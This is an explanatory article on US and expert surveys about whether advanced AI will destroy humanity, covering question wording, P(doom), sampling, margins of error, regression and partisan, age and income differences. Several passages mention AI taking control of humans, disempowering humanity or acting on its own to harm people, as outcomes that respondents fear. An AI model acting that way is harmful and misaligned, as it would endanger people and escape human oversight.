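# Who believes advanced AI is likely to destroy society: what surveys show about the predictors of AI-doom beliefs

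## What the surveys ask and how to read their numbers

AI-doom belief is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to cause human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or the collapse of society. Polls on the subject became common in 2023. In May of that year 61% of Americans told the polling company Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, as Reuters reported in *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Psychologists, forecasters and AI researchers have since run surveys too, and many have tried to work out what distinguishes people who hold the belief.

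Estimates of how common the belief is vary from poll to poll. In a mid-September 2026 Public First poll for Politico, 63% of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

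The pollsters used different questions and answer scales, and the headlines added up different sets of answers, so the forty-point drop in a fortnight almost certainly doesn't reflect an equal fall in opinion. The figures are close when one counts only the people at the top of each scale: 37% in the Public First poll called the risk almost certain or significant, 38% in Quinnipiac's were very concerned, and 33% in the Ipsos poll said "high risk". The similarity may be partly luck, since being very concerned about something is not the same as rating it very risky. Still, much of the gap between a third and three quarters depends on whether one includes the moderate answers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* treated everyone in the Public First figure as fearful, although 26 of those 63 points came from respondents who had chosen "moderate" on a scale of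 risk.

### P(doom) and what people mean by it

Experts often give a number instead of ticking a box. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, written in the usual mathematical notation for the probability of an event. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the term to an inside joke of the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community interested in probability and formal reasoning. The earliest use seems to be a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on their forum, LessWrong, in 2009. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of the risks.

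People use P(doom) to mean the probability of different events. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of them: AI kills everyone within five to ten years, AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years, or everyone dies shortly after somebody builds superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). One person can give these events very different probabilities. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 40% chance of killing everyone. Her P(doom) is 40% if the question assumes that AGI arrives, and 20% if the question doesn't assume this (0.5 × 0.4, ignoring any other way AI might kill everyone). The date also matters. A reader who replied to *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that someone who thinks current language models will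 never become AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to control, may give a high probability for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

P(doom) estimates also depend on what counts as doom. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on extinction and about 20% on an AI takeover, with some overlap between the two. Any of these figures could be taken as his P(doom). A comment under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* likewise complains that the term is used variously for takeover, extinction, and extinction caused by a takeover. The hardest case is disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Several expert surveys count it together with extinction, and it could make up most of the total for someone who thinks a powerful AI would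 probably keep people alive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and puts his own P(doom) above 95%, doesn't like the term either. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he argues that a useful estimate has to be conditional on what people do about the danger. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Cosmos Institute objects that nobody can check a P(doom) estimate, because there are no records to calculate it from. In 1662, by contrast, the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six, and anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation.

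That last objection matters less in a study of who believes what, because the study is about respondents' states of mind. But researchers do need to know which event respondents were picturing, and by when it would happen.

P(doom) also differs from AI-doom belief. "Likely" normally means more likely than not, so a person with a P(doom) of 10% does not hold the belief in the strict sense, though she may be alarmed and may have changed her career to focus on the problem. Some psychologists use the term more loosely for strongly negative attitudes to AI, which a person can hold without expecting AI to kill anyone.

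### Five ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people whether they agree with a statement. This measures their willingness to accept a sentence, so the choice of verb matters a great deal. Someone whose P(doom) is 1% can consistently agree that AI *could* end civilisation. People can also agree with two statements that seem opposed. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121%, so if the same people answered both items, at least 21% agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, but anyone who saw only the 69.5% would think the public is gloomier than it is.

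A likelihood scale comes closer to measuring the belief itself. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, 53% of Americans called it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become too advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both of these likely, though they are hard to reconcile, which is a reason for some caution about the 53% figure. Some respondents apparently take "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine it". The verbal options don't correspond to fixed percentages, so two people who tick the same box may have 15% and 60% in mind.

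Risk scales, like those of Public First and the October Ipsos poll, usually combine how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, though they look like likelihood scales. An engineer would call a 5% chance of a bridge collapsing a very high risk, and a respondent who gives extinction the same 5% chance could sensibly tick "high risk" too.

How concerned people are is an even weaker guide to what they believe will happen. A parent can be very concerned about a child crossing a busy road and still expect the child to cross safely. Concern grows with the stakes, so a small chance of extinction can be enough to justify it. Quinnipiac's wording allowed for even smaller probabilities, since its release refers to systems that "could potentially threaten" survival. A respondent who answered "very concerned" may still think that outcome is unlikely.

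Many voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat it as a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of the whole sample called extinction likely but did not name AI. The title slightly overstates this, since a person can care about AI and still rank two other issues higher. Even so, a measure of political priority would miss nearly everyone in this survey who thought extinction was likely.

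Surveys also differ in what they ask people to be concerned about. Quinnipiac University (2026) had used the same scale in March to ask about AI in general, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, which could cover anything from jobs to faked videos. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, and in June 52% were more concerned than excited. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Quinnipiac also found 73%, but for a different question. It also helps to compare AI with people's other worries. In March, Fox News (2026) found that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, but 86% said the same of inflation.

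Asking for a numerical probability avoids the vagueness of "somewhat likely" and lets a researcher compare people directly. But few people have a settled number for the end of the world, and some write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. The choice of summary statistic also matters more than usual. If nine people say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the median (the middle answer) is 2%, while the mean is 10.8%, and a journalist could accurately report either. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that the number is still worth asking for, partly because one can then ask "why?".

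Open questions show what is on people's minds before a pollster suggests anything. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults' spoken answers in March and April 2026, then transcribed and sorted them. A respondent who talks about his electricity bill may well say that extinction is likely if asked, so open questions are better for measuring salience than for counting believers. The results also depend on who sorts the answers.

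### Who gets asked, and who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. Pollsters usually draw addresses or telephone numbers at random and recruit people into a standing panel, which they then survey many times. Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, the source of the October ABC sample, is a panel of this kind. People without internet access are a difficulty for a survey about technology. To include them, Pew Research Center for years gave tablets and data plans to panel members who had no internet at home, and it now also interviews people by phone.

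An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take online surveys, typically for small rewards. It is cheap and quick to use, and weighting can make it resemble the population on traits such as age and education. But nobody knows how likely any given person was to join, and those who join may be more comfortable with computers than other people of the same age and education. That difference could skew survey results about AI.

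No census of AI researchers exists, so surveys of experts commonly use a list of people who have published at major AI conferences as their sampling frame. Such a list is public and fairly complete for those conferences, but it includes a student with one paper and omits a senior engineer whose employer doesn't let her publish. The results represent only people who publish at those conferences. Self-selected audiences are the weakest basis for a survey. When a newsletter or forum posts a poll for its readers, there is no list of invited people and so no response rate, and the readers came because the subject already interested them.

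Weighting corrects some of this. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of those who answer. The pollster gives each of them a weight of 2 (20/10) and everyone else a weight of 0.89 (80/90). If half of the young and 30% of the rest hold the belief, weighting raises the overall figure from 32% to 34%. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

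All this assumes that the people who answered have similar views to the people in the same categories who didn't. If their views differ, the results have nonresponse bias. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are very worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried reply and 10% of the others do, there will be 75 replies from each group, and half the field will appear to be very worried when only a quarter is. Weighting by country or seniority would not help unless worry varied with country or seniority, because the organisers do not know the opinions of nonrespondents.

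The error in this example comes from the two groups replying at different rates, not from the low overall response rate of 15%. If both groups had replied at 15%, the estimate would have been about right. A low response rate leaves room for bias but doesn't prove there is any, which is why disputes over expert surveys are so hard to settle.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. For a share p of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

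1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one. About 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. For the 33% of 2,545 people in the October poll, √(0.33 × 0.67/2,545) is about 0.0093, which gives a margin of about 1.8 points before weighting. Ipsos asked only half the sample several of that poll's questions, and if the extinction question was one of them, the margin is about 2.6 points. For a subgroup of 400 people with the same 33%, it is about 4.6 points. Because the margin depends on the square root of n, halving it requires four times as many people.

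Weighting widens the margin of error because when one person's answer counts twice, so does anything unusual about that person. Pollsters express this as a design effect, which was 1.67 for the probability panel of 1,320 adults in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The formula alone gives a margin of 2.7 points for a 50% answer. Multiplying that by √1.67 gives roughly the 3.48 points that the centre reports, which makes the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. Public First's published margin of 2.2 points matches the formula for 2,064 people without this correction, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

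Finding predictors, the characteristics that go with a higher or lower rate of the belief, means comparing subgroups, which have larger margins of error than the full sample. In a June poll of 4,531 adults, Ipsos (2026) reported a margin of 1.5 points for the full sample, 2.7 for Democrats and 2.6 for Republicans. The margin on the difference between the two parties is √(2.7² + 2.6²), or about 3.7 points, so a three-point gap could easily be chance. In twenty such comparisons between groups that don't actually differ, about one gap can be expected to exceed its margin by chance.

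In the methods note to an April poll, Ipsos (2026) warns that "sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls." The formula for sampling error does not account for badly worded questions or people who refused to answer. It also assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel is not.

### Crosstabs, regressions and causes

A crosstab is a table of answers by group, such as party or age, with nothing else held constant. A regression is a statistical model that estimates how far one characteristic goes with the answer while holding others constant. The two can give quite different pictures of the same data. Take an invented survey of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, which also records whether they use AI often:

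| Share holding the belief | Frequent users | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66 of 300 (22%) | 294 of 700 (42%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |
| Men | 140 of 700 (20%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

A crosstab by gender would contain only the last column, and a journalist would report a gap of ten points. Yet women who use AI often are only two points above men who use it often, and the gap among everyone else is also two points. Most of the ten points arise because fewer of the women are frequent users. A regression on these data would give

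share = 20 + 2 (if a woman) + 20 (if not a frequent user)

and anyone who read it would conclude that use matters a good deal and gender hardly at all.

The figures are made up, and real ones may look nothing like them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans are worried about AI and that 48% of daily users are, which is hardly a difference. (Worry is not belief, of course, so the comparison is a loose one.)

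Neither method shows cause. In the invented survey, using AI might make people less afraid of it, but it is just as possible that people who expect AI to destroy society avoid using it. Another factor, such as distrust of large companies, might lead people both to avoid AI products and to fear the worst, and a regression can't control for that factor if the survey didn't measure it.

A regression can also hold too much constant. Suppose being a woman makes a person less likely to use AI at work, perhaps because of the jobs women tend to hold, and using AI less makes the belief more likely. Then the ten-point gap is a real effect of gender, and the regression has removed most of it. Whether ten or two is the right answer depends on what one thinks causes what, and the table doesn't show that. To find out whether use changes belief, a researcher would have to pick people at random, get them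 to use AI more, and compare their answers with everyone else's.

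## National polls: how many people hold the belief, and in which groups

Between October 2025 and October 2026, seven pollsters asked national samples of Americans whether AI might destroy, overpower or harm humanity. The first, Yahoo/YouGov (2025), interviewed 1,770 adults online. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll on whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm them. The table gives each question as worded in the pollster's release or a news report on it, so the questionnaires may differ by a word or two.

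| Fieldwork | Poll and sample | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov: 1,770 adults, online | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely | Android Central |
| 28 February–2 March 2026 | Fox News: 1,004 registered voters, picked at random from a voter file, mostly by phone | How concerned are you that AI will eventually take control of humans? | 52% extremely or very concerned | Fox News |
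| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument: 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico: 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News: Americans nationwide | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do | CBS News |
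| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac: adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University |
| 9–13 October 2026 | Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post: 2,545 adults, probability panel | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |

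All seven polls covered only the United States. The party differences described below depend a good deal on American politics, so they are a poor guide to opinion in other countries.

### How many Americans hold the belief

Only two of the seven pollsters asked how likely the catastrophe is. YouGov got 53%, and The Argument, the magazine that published Jain's figures, got 27%. Sampling error can't explain a difference that big. Worry also seems unlikely to have halved in the seven months between the two polls, since attitudes to AI were becoming more negative. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes surveys by Bentley University and Gallup in which the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% within a year.

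The format of the YouGov question is a more likely explanation. Respondents rated several possible futures, and majorities called all five that Android Central lists at least somewhat likely, including the hopeful one that AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change (60%). The figures ranged only from 53%, for AI destroying humanity, to 64%, for AI being able to do any intellectual task a human can. Destroying humanity did come last, so people weren't answering at random, but many of them seem willing to call almost any forecast about AI at least somewhat likely.

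Even the 53% majority is uncertain, because Yahoo/YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, which puts the low end at 49.9%. That margin is about a third wider than the simple formula gives for 1,770 people, presumably because it allows for weighting.

Public First's scale is more helpful, because a reader can see how many people chose each answer. Only "almost certain" clearly means that the respondent thinks destruction more likely than not, and 17% chose it. Some of the 20% who called the risk significant probably think destruction likely too, so the share of believers is between 17% and 37%. The Argument's 27% is in the middle of that range. About a quarter of American adults seems the best single guess, but it is rough, because The Argument polled only registered voters and people who choose the most extreme answer in an online survey don't always mean it.

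The share who saw a high risk of human extinction in the October Ipsos poll, 33%, is in the same range. Respondents distinguished between the dangers of AI, with 73% seeing a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% of greater economic inequality. According to The Pulse of NH, 34% saw a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier, about the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Anyone who took the scales literally should rate easier everyday tasks as far more likely than extinction, so some respondents were probably using both questions to express how much they like AI.

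"High risk" may also combine two answers. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz on the Washington Post's coverage of the poll, describes the answers on job losses as "high or very high". If ABC News also combined those two answers for extinction, fewer than 33% chose "very high".

Respondents who expect an AI catastrophe may be picturing a dictator or terrorist using powerful software rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This distinction doesn't affect a count of people who expect AI to cause extinction, but it greatly affects a count of those who expect machines to take over.

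Questions about pausing AI measure support for a policy rather than belief that AI is likely to destroy society, so they are not in the table. In the Public First poll, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. These shares are well above any reasonable estimate of how many people hold the belief. People can want a pause because they worry about jobs or faked videos, or because they think a 2% chance of extinction is too high.

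### Republicans and Democrats

Political party is the only characteristic for which more than one pollster published figures on extinction or loss of control, and those pollsters found opposite differences between the parties.

Republicans were probably more worried than other voters in the March Fox News poll. It asked voters whether they were extremely, very, not very or not at all concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, with no middle answer. The most concerned groups were very conservative voters (63%), supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%), households with incomes below $50,000 (59%), Hispanic voters (58%) and Republicans (58%). Fox's article lists only the most worried groups and gives no figure for Democrats, but the figure for non-Republicans can be roughly estimated. If Republicans made up 45% of the sample, everyone else must have averaged about 47% for the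 total to come to 52%. That 11-point gap exceeds its margin of error, which is about 6 points for samples of that size.

In the spring of 2026, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats that AI would take control of people, but they also viewed AI more favourably. Seven weeks after the question about control, Fox News (2026) asked a new sample for their view of AI. 53% of Republicans and 57% of MAGA supporters had a favourable view, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable one.

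By mid-September the order had changed, at least on Public First's question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the answers of people who voted for Trump and for Kamala Harris in 2024. In each group, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain. Another 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters called the risk significant, and 27% and 29% called it moderate. These add up to 61% and 72%, but The Express Tribune reports 60% and 70%. Rounding can explain the one-point gap for Trump voters but not quite the two-point gap for Harris voters, so one of the published figures may be slightly off.

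In September, Trump and Harris voters in the sample were equally likely to be almost certain that advanced AI will destroy society, so party hardly predicted AI-doom belief in this strict sense. Nearly all of the gap between the two groups came from Harris voters being more likely to call the risk "significant", a serious danger that might not materialise. With 700 voters in each group, though, chance could hide a real difference of up to about four points in the share who are almost certain.

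In October the difference was plain. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction, against 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. ABC News did not give the sizes of these groups, so a check on sampling error has to assume some. With 700 Democrats and 700 Republicans, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60/700 + 0.24 × 0.76/700) ≈ 0.0246

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.8 points. The 16-point gap is more than three times that, and the true gap probably lies between 11 and 21 points.

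Chance is not a believable explanation for the 16-point gap, even under harsher assumptions. If Ipsos asked only half the sample about extinction, there would be perhaps 350 people from each party and a margin of error of 6.8 points. A design effect as large as the 1.67 in the Annenberg survey would raise that margin to 8.8 points. Chance could believably explain the gap only if each group had about 63 people or fewer, which is not possible in a national sample of this size. The six-point gap between Democrats and independents is less certain. It barely exceeds the margin of about 5 points for groups of 700, and it is smaller than the margin for groups of 350.

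### What could explain the reversal

The question changed between March and October, but the news changed too, and President Trump took a side.

Question wording is the best-supported explanation for the difference. Fox News used the same methods in March and April, but the two polls gave opposite impressions of which party was more hostile to AI. If the order can flip between topics within seven weeks, the difference between "take control of humans" in March and "human extinction" in October could appear without any change in opinion. The questions also differed in whether they asked about concern or risk. Fox polled registered voters, about three quarters of them through live interviewers, while Ipsos surveyed all adults through its panel.

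It is less clear why talk of control would alarm conservatives in particular. They may have thought of technology companies telling people what to do. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) partly fits that idea, but in the same June poll Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to feel that they control technology rather than the reverse. The March question was about what AI will do "eventually", so perhaps they felt in control for now but doubted that it would last.

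The October poll also allows a weak test of the wording explanation. The listed risk closest to Fox's question was people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans saw as a high risk. This suggests that not every mention of control is enough to put Republicans ahead. But relying on a chatbot for every decision is very different from an AI seizing power, and a person could easily worry about only one of them.

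By October, Democrats were more pessimistic about nearly every aspect of AI. The Pulse of NH reports that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, also a 16-point gap. The gap on inequality was 30 points (66% against 36%). The extinction answers may largely reflect this general dislike, but it can't be the full explanation, because Democrats already disliked AI more in April, only weeks after Republicans had ranked highest on AI taking control.

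The warnings from AI laboratories came shortly before the autumn polls. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Public First began its interviews on 13 September, while these events were in the news.

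News of this kind could well have raised the number of worried people, but it would normally do so in both parties. The warnings would have had to persuade Democrats much more than Republicans to reverse which party was more worried. They may not have moved the public as a whole. Quinnipiac University found at the end of September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, but this doesn't show whether views on extinction changed. In the Public First poll, about half of respondents thought that the AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

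The parties may have responded differently because of Trump's reaction. He called warnings about AI a "hoax" and rejected a proposal by left-wing Senator Bernie Sanders to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. People often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, so Trump's dismissiveness may have made Republicans less worried and Democrats more worried.

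If so, the gap should have grown as his position became better known, but the polls don't clearly show that it did. In September, the share of Harris voters who called the risk almost certain or significant was 9 points higher than the share of Trump voters, and in October the gap between the parties on high risk was 16 points. The margin of error on that 7-point increase is about 7 points, even before allowing for weighting. The polls also grouped people differently. Public First used past vote, and many independents voted for Harris or Trump, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than committed Democrats and Republicans do.

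Comparing MAGA supporters with other Republicans would be a better test. In March, MAGA supporters were slightly more worried than Republicans overall (61% against 58%). If they have since followed Trump, they should now be less worried than other Republicans. Ipsos distinguished the two groups, and ABC News reported that 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans, but it did not report the two groups' answers on extinction separately. The sample was probably large enough to compare them. About six in ten Republicans were MAGA supporters, so 700 Republicans would include about 420 MAGA supporters and 280 others, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference of seven points or more.

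Many Republicans also seem not to take their cue from him. In September, 44% of Trump voters backed a pause in AI development and 40% wanted it to continue. In October, 54% of Republicans said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. People can favour regulation without expecting extinction, but those who gave these answers probably don't think the whole subject is a hoax.

Wording probably explains some of the reversal and could explain all of it. Trump's dismissal may also have contributed. The warnings could have widened the gap only if the two parties' supporters reacted to them differently. None of the seven pollsters has published results by party for the same extinction question from both before and after September. Until Fox News or another pollster repeats a question word for word, there is no good evidence that supporters of either party have changed their minds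 about extinction.

### Age, gender, education, income and ethnicity

Much less information is available about the other characteristics. Anadolu Agency's report in The Express Tribune says concern in the Public First poll spanned gender and age groups, but gives no numbers. The Blaze asked Politico for demographic details and got no reply before its deadline. ABC News's report on the October poll broke down the extinction answers only by party. The Argument reserves its full crosstabs for paying subscribers.

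Younger adults have a more negative view of AI in general. In October, 65% of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those aged 40 or over. Semafor reports a similar pattern in the Bentley-Gallup survey, where nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good. Adults under 50 were also somewhat more likely than average to see a high risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI (67%, against 62% overall). Younger adults may not be more likely to expect extinction, though, because a group's general view of AI doesn't always match its fear of a takeover. Last spring, Republicans liked AI more than Democrats did but were more worried that it would take over. No age group appeared among the most concerned in Fox's March poll.

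No pollster gave separate figures for women and men on extinction or loss of control. The available figures by gender cover usefulness and general opinion. In March Fox News found that 66% of men under 45 thought AI useful in their daily lives, while 63% of women without a college degree did not. In April 60% of women without a degree had an unfavourable view of AI. Neither women nor men as a whole were on the March list of the groups most concerned about AI taking control. This suggests that any gender gap was modest, though it could still be the case that, say, 56% of women and 48% of men were concerned.

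Education is even harder to assess because the only figures are these for women without a degree. They don't show whether less educated people are more negative about AI, or women are, or only women with less education.

The evidence for a link with income is slightly better. In the March poll, 59% of voters in households with incomes below $50,000 were extremely or very concerned that AI will take control. If they were a third of the sample, the remaining voters averaged between 48% and 49%, and the gap of about ten points is larger than its margin of error of about 6.5. Other Fox results are consistent with this. In the poorer households, 61% of voters found AI of little or no use, while in April 54% of those in households with incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of it. But Fox's article names only the groups with the highest figures, and some of those may be high by chance.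 Low-income households also include many retired people and people without degrees.

That problem is worse for ethnicity. Among Hispanic voters, 58% were worried about AI taking control, compared with 52% of all voters. Fox News (2026) shows results only for groups of at least 100 people, and its sample of 1,004 registered voters probably didn't include many more than 100 Hispanic voters. The margin of error for 100 people is nearly 10 points, so the six-point difference doesn't show that Hispanic voters were more worried than others. Fox's article gives no AI figures for White or Black voters, although it reports results for all three groups on another question.

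Some of these differences might reflect who uses AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes Chapman University's annual survey of fears, in which people who use AI a lot worried about it less. The reporter, David Brancaccio, said he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity had reassured them or whether technology enthusiasts were optimists to begin with. The AI fears in Chapman's top ten were about harm to politics and the economy, not extinction. The Yahoo and YouGov survey with the "destroy humanity" question also asked whether people had ever used a chatbot (58% had and 42% had not), so the two groups' answers about extinction could be compared without new interviews.

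## Studies that weigh several predictors at once

The national polls compare groups on one characteristic at a time, usually political party. Several research teams have put age, gender, education, income and politics into a single regression, but few modelled belief in AI doom. Most asked whether people like AI, trust it or want it regulated, and those answers don't reliably predict who expects extinction.

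### Support for AI in 2018

An early study of this kind, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), analysed a YouGov survey of 2,000 US adults conducted in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Respondents received a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, then said how far they supported or opposed its further development. Overall, 41% supported it and 22% opposed it.

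Zhang and Dafoe then predicted support from eleven characteristics at once. They measured support in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers spread around the average. People with experience of programming or computer science scored 0.30 higher than those without it, the largest difference. Democrats scored 0.20 higher than Republicans, graduates 0.18 higher than people with a high-school education or less, and men 0.17 higher than women. Households with incomes over $100,000 scored 0.16 higher than those with less than $30,000, as did people without a religion compared with Christians. People aged 38 to 72 were slightly less supportive than younger adults.

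These differences are small. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen man is more favourable than an otherwise similar woman about 55% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The figure is only about 58% when someone with programming experience is compared with an otherwise similar person without it.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Of the respondents, 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed it. Programmers (0.36), people with high incomes (0.19) and men (0.18) were again more supportive. But graduates no longer differed from people with a high-school education, and older people no longer differed clearly from younger ones. When Zhang and Dafoe also held support for AI in general constant, graduates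 were slightly less supportive of high-level machine intelligence than the least educated.

Respondents also judged how high-level machine intelligence would affect humanity in the long run, assuming it would exist one day. This question came close to measuring AI-doom belief. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" and another 22 percent chose "on balance bad". The first answer is hard to interpret because the word "possibly" makes it also suit someone who expects a disaster that most people would survive.

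Zhang and Dafoe did not break down the 12% by age, gender or any other characteristic. Women, people with low incomes and people who had never programmed were slightly less supportive of developing such machines, but that doesn't show that they were overrepresented among the 12%. Support for development had a correlation of 0.69 with expecting a good outcome, so the two answers share only about half of their variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Group differences as small as those in support could easily disappear or reverse in expected outcomes.

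### Who expected extinction in 2023

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, surveyed 2,444 American adults recruited through Prolific, an opt-in survey website. From their answers it estimated that 9% of the population thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. In a YouGov poll shortly before, where the question had no time frame, 44% of respondents called extinction very or somewhat likely.

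Rethink Priorities used multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate the whole population's views from the answers of Prolific users. The researchers first used a regression to estimate how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then predicted an answer for every combination of those traits and weighted each prediction by the number of people in the country with that combination. Like ordinary weighting, this can't correct for Prolific users thinking differently from other people with the same traits.

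Older respondents were less likely to give extinction any real chance, but Rethink Priorities does not report a coefficient, so the size of this trend is unclear. One plausible reason is that older people were much more doubtful that AI will ever become more intelligent than humans, which would give them less reason to fear that it will wipe people out. Among all adults, 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than humans. Women were also more doubtful about this than men, yet they were more pessimistic about whether AI would do more good than harm.

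The oldest respondents were the least inclined to expect extinction but the most supportive of a pause in AI research. Rethink Priorities also found that, with age and other demographics held constant, people who rated extinction within 50 years as more likely were more supportive of a pause. The two findings are compatible because the second compares people of the same age. Older people may want a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as a general wariness of new technology, and those reasons could outweigh their lower fear of extinction.

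Some people might hide the belief for fear of looking foolish. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to estimate how many Americans think extinction within ten years is at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, both above the 9% who said so themselves. The gap may mean that some respondents hid the belief out of embarrassment, but people may also overestimate how worried others are.

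### How the commonest answer can be 1% and the median 15%

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities surveyed another 2,407 US adults by the same method and asked them the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was about 15% and the mean was 26%. Rethink Priorities estimated that 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

One set of answers can produce all of these figures. Suppose that out of 100 people, 13 say 0%, 16 say 1%, 7 say 5%, 12 say 10% and 4 say 15%, while the other 48 give answers scattered between 20% and 100%. The most common answer is 1%, because no other number is chosen by as many people. The median is 15%, because the 50th and 51st answers are both 15% when ranked from lowest to highest. If the top 48 answers average about 49%, the mean is 26%.

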